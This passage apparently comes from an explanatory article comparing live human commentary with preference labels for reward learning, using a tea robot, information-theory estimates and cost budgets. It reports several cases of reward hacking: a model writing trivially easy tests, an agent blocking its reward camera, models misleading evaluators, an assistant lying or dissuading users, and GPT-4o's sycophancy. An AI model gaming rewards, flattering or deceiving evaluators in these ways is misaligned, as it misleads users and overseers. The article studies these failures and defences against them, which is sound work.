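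Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass, for example by giving every test the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better, held-back tests. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but wrote much better programs. In another test, an agent in a simple grid could block the camera that its reward depended on and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between ordinary training and MONA in this grid. It also introduced several ways to learn the approval from data, which matters for live commentary because nobody could comment on every step of a long training run.

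The protection depends on when the observer speaks. If the observer praises the turn only after the tea has arrived, because it came quickly, the robot will still learn to turn away. Farquhar and colleagues found that gaming over several steps can return when approval depends on outcomes. Live remarks therefore suit MONA better than critiques written afterwards, provided that the observer speaks before the consequences appear. Methods that spread a remark over the past few seconds weaken the protection slightly, since praise for hurrying can also reinforce the earlier turn.

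A developer can do this and still check outcomes by giving the reward for the outcome only to the step that produced it. When the tea arrives, the developer can then reward the last movement without also rewarding the turn that hid the cup.

MONA can't stop an agent from gaming the observer in a single step. If one flattering sentence wins approval, the agent will learn to flatter. MONA may also prevent the agent from learning excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend training the systems of the time with MONA, because they thought those systems weren't dangerous enough to justify its drawbacks.

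### Adding commentators

Several observers should help when each is fooled by different things, but they help much less when an agent has learned tricks that work on most people. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes after the model's training.

A majority vote can even raise the approval rate for wrong answers. Suppose five people judge each wrong answer independently, at the approval rates in the first row of the table for Wen and colleagues' experiments. Before training, each person approves 46.7% of wrong answers, and a majority approves about 44%. After training, each person approves 70.2%, and a majority approves about 84%. Requiring all five to approve would cut this to about 17%, but would also reject many correct answers.

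Commentators who see different things are more useful than extra commentators who see the same thing. A second person watching from the side would have spotted the robot hand's trick at once, while ten more people watching the same video probably wouldn't have. For a chatbot that might target its users, the second commentator should be someone the model has no information about.

Williams and colleagues tried something similar by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but the results varied. In the booking test, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The safety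 examples did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

### Keeping some commentary out of training

Developers can also collect people's comments on an agent without training on them. The agent then gets no reward for pleasing the commentators, so their comments can reveal gaming that the training rewards have missed.

OpenAI had commentary like this before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some of its expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, although none named sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and the automated tests looked good, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such concerns even when the numbers look good.

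Commentators who think they are only evaluating an agent may give remarks about as useful for training as those who know they are teaching it. In another experiment by Knox and colleagues, 27 people knew that a Tetris agent was learning from their feedback, while 30 thought they were only criticizing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and the agents trained on it performed about equally well.

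Evaluators can still fall for tricks that the agent learned from someone else. Wen and colleagues' question-answering models misled evaluators whose judgements had not been used to train them. Evaluators therefore need advantages that the training commentators lacked, such as more time or access to the true outcome. Developers also have to limit how often they use the same evaluators to choose between versions. If they produce 50 versions and keep the one the evaluators like best, they are selecting for approval even if they never train on the evaluators' remarks.

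People disagree about how much commentary to hold back from training. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still says users' ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. One compromise would be to train on specific complaints that software can check and keep general praise for evaluation. An agent could still try to avoid complaints by hiding its mistakes, but seeking praise would no longer increase its reward.

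## Is commentary better value than preference labels?

Agents can game both preference labels and commentary, so the choice depends largely on how much a developer learns from each hour of a person's time. Labels are quick to give and easy to use. Commentary can convey more, but a system has to interpret it first.

### How much can a label or a remark tell an agent?

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A preference label is an answer of this kind, so it conveys at most one bit, and less if the labeller makes mistakes. If either clip is equally likely to be the better one and the labeller errs with probability p, the label conveys

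I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A label from someone who errs a quarter of the time carries 1 − 0.5 − 0.311, or about 0.19, bits of information. If the labeller errs only a tenth of the time, each label carries 0.53 bits, nearly three times as much.

Speech carries far more information than preference labels, but most of it has nothing to do with the reward. Coupé and colleagues (2019) recorded people reading the same texts aloud in 17 languages and estimated that speech conveys about 39 bits per second on average. At that rate, one second of speech would contain as much information as 200 labels from the less accurate labeller. The estimate measures how hard each syllable is to predict, so speech unrelated to the agent's task would have about the same rate as useful commentary.

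A developer cares about how much a remark reduces uncertainty about what the person wants. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this measure to choose which clips a robot should ask about:

I(w; q) = H(w) − E[H(w | q)]

Here w is the list of weights the person gives to features of the task, q is their answer, and H is the uncertainty in bits. The last term is the average uncertainty that remains after the answer.

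Suppose an observer disliked the tea robot's last trip, and the robot considers four reasons equally likely: it passed too close to the chair, moved too fast, tilted the cup or made too much noise. Its uncertainty is two bits. The observer says "too close to the chair", and a language model interprets such remarks correctly 90% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other three reasons. About 0.63 bits of uncertainty remain, so the remark conveys 1.37 bits. It would take at least eight comparisons to convey as much with preference labels that are wrong 25% of the time.

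The comment "It's got the cup" tells us nothing about the reward, and repeating "too close to the chair" on the next trip tells us much less than it did the first time. A comparison can also tell us nothing about the reward if the two clips differ only in ways the person doesn't care about.

### Testing remarks against comparisons

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few direct tests of commentary against preference labels. Its system learns from remarks such as "move farther from the stove". One neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers, φ, and another turns each remark into a list, ψ. Training adjusts both networks so that a remark's ψ matches the difference between the φ lists of the two clips it compares.

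When a person comments on a new clip, the system adds the two lists to represent an imaginary, improved clip. It then trains a reward model r as if the person had preferred the improved clip to the real one:

P(improved clip preferred) = exp(r(φ + ψ)) / (exp(r(φ + ψ)) + exp(r(φ)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, and alone it would extract no more information than a label does. The system gets additional information from the remarks the person didn't make. Someone who mentions the stove could have asked for more speed instead, so the system also assumes they would prefer the clip farther from the stove to a faster one.

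Ten people tested both kinds of feedback on a real robot arm, which had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person answered 20 queries of each kind, either typing a remark about one clip or choosing between two. After every five queries, they rated the clip that the learned reward model scored highest. Ratings over the whole session were significantly higher with language. Language queries also took 11.3% less time, including typing, probably because people watched only one clip. Nine people were satisfied with the time efficiency of language and one with that of comparisons, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than language (six).

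This is good evidence for language because the users were real and the number of queries was equal. However, people typed their remarks after each clip, so the test doesn't include the time pressure and delay of live commentary. The networks had also trained beforehand on 192 clips and 297 sentences about the robot's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon, and the users' time doesn't include that preparation.

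The comparisons could also have been better, since the system chose the clips at random. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested an interface that lets people explore many behaviours and compare groups of them. After 21 minutes of feedback with each tool, the average reward was 1,043 with the new interface and 648 with ordinary pairs, a 61% gain without any language. The new interface produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. An advantage for language feedback over randomly chosen pairs might therefore disappear against a well-designed comparison tool.

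Comparisons can also take more time and effort than comments. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal and gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. Open-ended comments, spoken or typed, took 6 minutes 16 seconds on average. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 choices, and participants had made only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. Participants also reported a lower workload for commenting than for comparing on every scale.

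Shankar and colleagues didn't compare how well the robot behaved after each kind of feedback, so the study is evidence about how much effort each kind takes, but not about how much the robot improves for that effort. A system that chose its questions carefully would also need fewer than 153 questions. The fastest method was a questionnaire, which took 4 minutes 10 seconds. If a designer already knows which three settings matter, a questionnaire may be better than asking people to talk or make comparisons.

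### Testing words against other kinds of feedback

Two other studies combine language with physical corrections or demonstrations. An older study, from 2021, compares advice (mostly directions and places to go) with demonstrations and rewards. These studies help show what richer feedback adds, but none of them compares it with preference labels.

In QuickLAP's simulated tests, learning from words alone worked about as well as learning from words and steering together. Abi Nader and colleagues then tested the system with 15 non-experts, who spoke while correcting a simulated car with a real steering wheel. For them, combining words and steering produced significantly lower error than using either alone. Participants said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't match any feature on the system's list, and one said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. Experiments with simulated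 speakers may therefore make language look more valuable than it is.

In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot learns from an instruction which parts of a demonstration matter. The robot represents a scene as 19 numbers. If the instruction is "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. Training then penalizes the reward model if changing an irrelevant number changes the predicted reward.

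In simulation, this method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an older method. The older method received the same instructions but used them only as an extra input, so the saving came from how the new method used them. Hwang and colleagues also tested the new method on a real robot, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts who were following assigned preferences. The gap in true reward between the best available movement and the one the robot chose was 44.8% smaller than with the older method.

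Watkins and colleagues counted each piece of supervision as one unit, whether it was a reward, a demonstrated action or a place to head for. In simulated mazes with a scripted coach, the agent needed about an eighth as many units with the best kind of advice as with demonstrations, and less than a twentieth as many as with rewards. These totals include the units the agent needed to learn what the advice meant, which the savings offset after four new mazes.

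But the researchers acknowledge that a reward from a program and a carefully chosen destination don't take the same effort, so they ran a small test with human coaches, who clicked on the screen instead of speaking. In a grid game, agents trained on 30 minutes of advice did slightly worse on average than those trained on 30 minutes of demonstrations. With only three people per condition, the difference could easily be chance. The test does show why it's better to compare methods by equal time than by equal numbers of remarks.

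### What do labels and remarks cost?

A human preference label costs around $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, according to Lambert's 2025 book. A label from an AI model such as GPT-4o cost less than one cent. Prices vary with the length and difficulty of the task, and usually cover recruitment and quality checks as well as the annotator's time. Suhr and Artzi's card game, which had approval buttons, cost about 34 cents per instruction.

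Experts cost much more. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to help train AI models, reported in October 2025 that these specialists earned over $85 an hour on average. The developer pays more than that because Mercor takes a share.

Software transcription adds little to the cost of commentary. OpenAI launched its Whisper transcription service in 2023 at $0.006 per minute, or 36 cents an hour. Human transcribers have typically charged one to two dollars a minute, which can be more than the observer earns for speaking. Using a language model to interpret a short remark adds about the price of an AI-generated label.

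Written thoughts have been far more expensive than spoken ones. In 2021, MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project offered authors $20 for each step of a story, with about 300 words per step, or nearly seven cents a word. Someone who earns $30 an hour and speaks 150 words a minute costs about a third of a cent per word. The two products are very different, since MIRI wanted coherent fiction with carefully written reasoning. Speech is attractive to anyone who needs a lot of text because it costs less, but the lower price doesn't show that a spoken word is as useful as a written one.

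### A budget for the tea robot

Suppose a developer needs 1,000 bits of information about how people want the tea robot to behave. All the figures below are assumptions except the transcription price and the information in each label.

Annotators who label preferences cost $30 an hour and choose wrongly a quarter of the time. Each label takes them 25 seconds, in which they watch two ten-second clips and choose one. The developer needs about 5,300 labels, which take 36.8 hours.

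For commentary, observers also cost $30 an hour and make four remarks a minute. One of the four is useful and conveys 1.37 bits, as in the chair example. The developer needs 730 useful remarks, which take 12.2 hours. Interpreting each remark costs one cent, and an engineer spends five hours at $60 an hour setting up and checking the system. The last column shows the results if observers make only one useful remark every three minutes.

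| Cost | Labels | Commentary, one useful remark per minute | Commentary, one useful remark every three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's time | $1,104 | $365 | $1,095 |
| Transcription | none | $4 | $13 |
| Interpreting remarks | none | $29 | $88 |
| Setting up and checking | none | $300 | $300 |
| Total | $1,104 | $698 | $1,496 |

Commentary is cheaper than preference labels only if observers make a useful remark at least once every two minutes or so. The rate could plausibly fall below that, because people tend to comment less as an agent improves, and their later remarks often repeat earlier ones.

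More accurate labels can also reverse the result. If annotators err only 10% of the time, the developer needs about 1,900 labels, which cost $392. Labels are cheaper than the better of the two commentary scenarios when the error rate is below about 19%. The price of transcription hardly matters, since a tenfold increase would add only about $40 to that scenario.

The budget adds up bits regardless of what they are about. But 1,000 bits about the chair are less useful than 200 bits about everything that matters, and labels and remarks may cover different things. The budget also leaves out the cost of running the robot.

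AI-generated labels would be cheaper than either method. If the model made no more mistakes than the annotators, 5,300 labels would be enough, and at one cent each they would cost $53. But the clips alone don't show whether a particular household minds the noise, so it makes sense to have people answer questions like that and use a model for the rest.

### Which method suits which task?

Commentary has its clearest advantage over preference labels in long physical tasks. Comparing two five-minute attempts takes at least ten minutes, so a person can produce at most six labels an hour. With a 25% error rate, six labels convey about 1.1 bits. An observer who made just one useful remark every three minutes would convey about 27 bits an hour. Cutting the attempts into short clips makes labels much more efficient, but a ten-second clip may end before a viewer can tell that the robot has put a cup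 too near the edge of the table.

A remark can also specify how far and when to move, which a label can't. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a person watched a video of a failed attempt and wrote one sentence, such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turned the sentence into a small adjustment, which the system added to the robot's movements on every later attempt. Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write.

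After the researchers moved the base of a real robot, these sentences raised its success at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 out of 30 attempts to 30 out of 30, in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24. At $30 an hour, a sentence that fixes ten attempts costs less than 70 cents. GPT-5 mini watched failures in a simulator and wrote similar corrections, but they didn't fix any of the failures.

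The sentences didn't help the robot fold a shirt or stack boxes, and it failed all 30 attempts with or without them. Kwon and colleagues sorted the failures of two robot policies in simulation and found that over 70% of the failing instructions involved the wrong target or an abandoned plan, which adjusting the movement can't fix. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves after watching the videos, so ordinary people commenting live would probably be less precise. For planning failures, a coach's step-by-step instructions are more useful, and π0.5 improved with a fairly small set of them.

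Labels are a good choice for short texts. Someone can read two 50-word answers side by side in about 25 seconds, and nobody has to work out which moment a remark refers to. Commentary may still be worth using when users already comment on the answers for their own reasons. A developer who has their consent then pays only to process the comments, so even a small improvement may justify the cost.

When experts do the labeling, most of the cost may be the time they spend reading. If a lawyer who earns $85 an hour spends 20 minutes comparing two contracts, the label costs about $28, or $53 per bit of information if the lawyer is wrong a tenth of the time. It would be wasteful to record only the choice, since explaining it aloud for one more minute adds just $1.42. If the lawyer says that one contract leaves out a limit on liability, the developer can look for the same problem in other contracts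 without paying the lawyer to read them.

When a program such as a chess engine or a test suite can check the result, people shouldn't use commentary or preference labels to check it. A short comment can still identify a quality the program misses, such as how easy code is to read, and labels can measure how much people care about that quality.

### Using labels and commentary together

People can use words to identify what matters, but find it hard to put a number on how much. The tea robot's observer might say "keep further from the chair, but don't take all day", which identifies distance and speed but not how many extra seconds a wider path is worth. If eight answers to that question were equally likely, well-chosen comparisons could settle it in three choices if the observer never made a mistake, or in 16 or more with a 25% error rate. Without commentary to narrow the comparisons first,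 many choices would be wasted on clips that differ in noise or tilt.

Merker and colleagues tested a similar division of labour, except that the robot did the explaining. Their robot first learns from demonstrations and sorts the task's features into those the person taught well, those they taught badly and those that are probably irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the badly taught ones and assumes that the rest have almost no weight. It then asks mostly about the badly taught features, and it can explain to the person which feature to focus on. In simulation, the robot's choices earned 13.0% more reward than with the standard method after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten.

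Twelve people then answered ten questions per task about clips of a simulated robot carrying coffee. Both the better starting point and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of badly taught features and told participants what to want, so the benefit in a real home might be smaller. Live commentary could supply part of that list, for example if someone said during a demonstration that they had forgotten about the laptop.

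People can also explain their choices. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) asked evaluators to compare videos of two robot policies and write down the reason for each choice. It found that requiring a reason made the labels more accurate, so explanations can be useful even if no system learns from them. If the error rate fell from 25% to 20%, the earlier formula would give 0.28 bits per label instead of 0.19. Writing the reason could then add up to 12 seconds to a 25-second comparison without reducing the information collected per second.

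A system can also train on the reasons for a person's preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) pairs each choice with an explanation in the person's own words, to keep the reward model from relying on coincidences. If the better clips of the tea robot happen to show it near a window, labels alone might teach the model to reward being near windows. An explanation such as "It kept the cup level" gives the real reason for the preference.

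Directing people's attention to one feature can eventually make the learned reward worse. This happened in some of the simulations by Merker and colleagues. Explanations helped at first, but as the questions continued, the robot learned more and more about one badly taught feature and nothing about how to balance it against the others. Some participants also struggled with this balance, and one wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the feature compared with everything else. The researchers suggest broadening the questions as each feature becomes clear, but they haven't yet tested when to do so.
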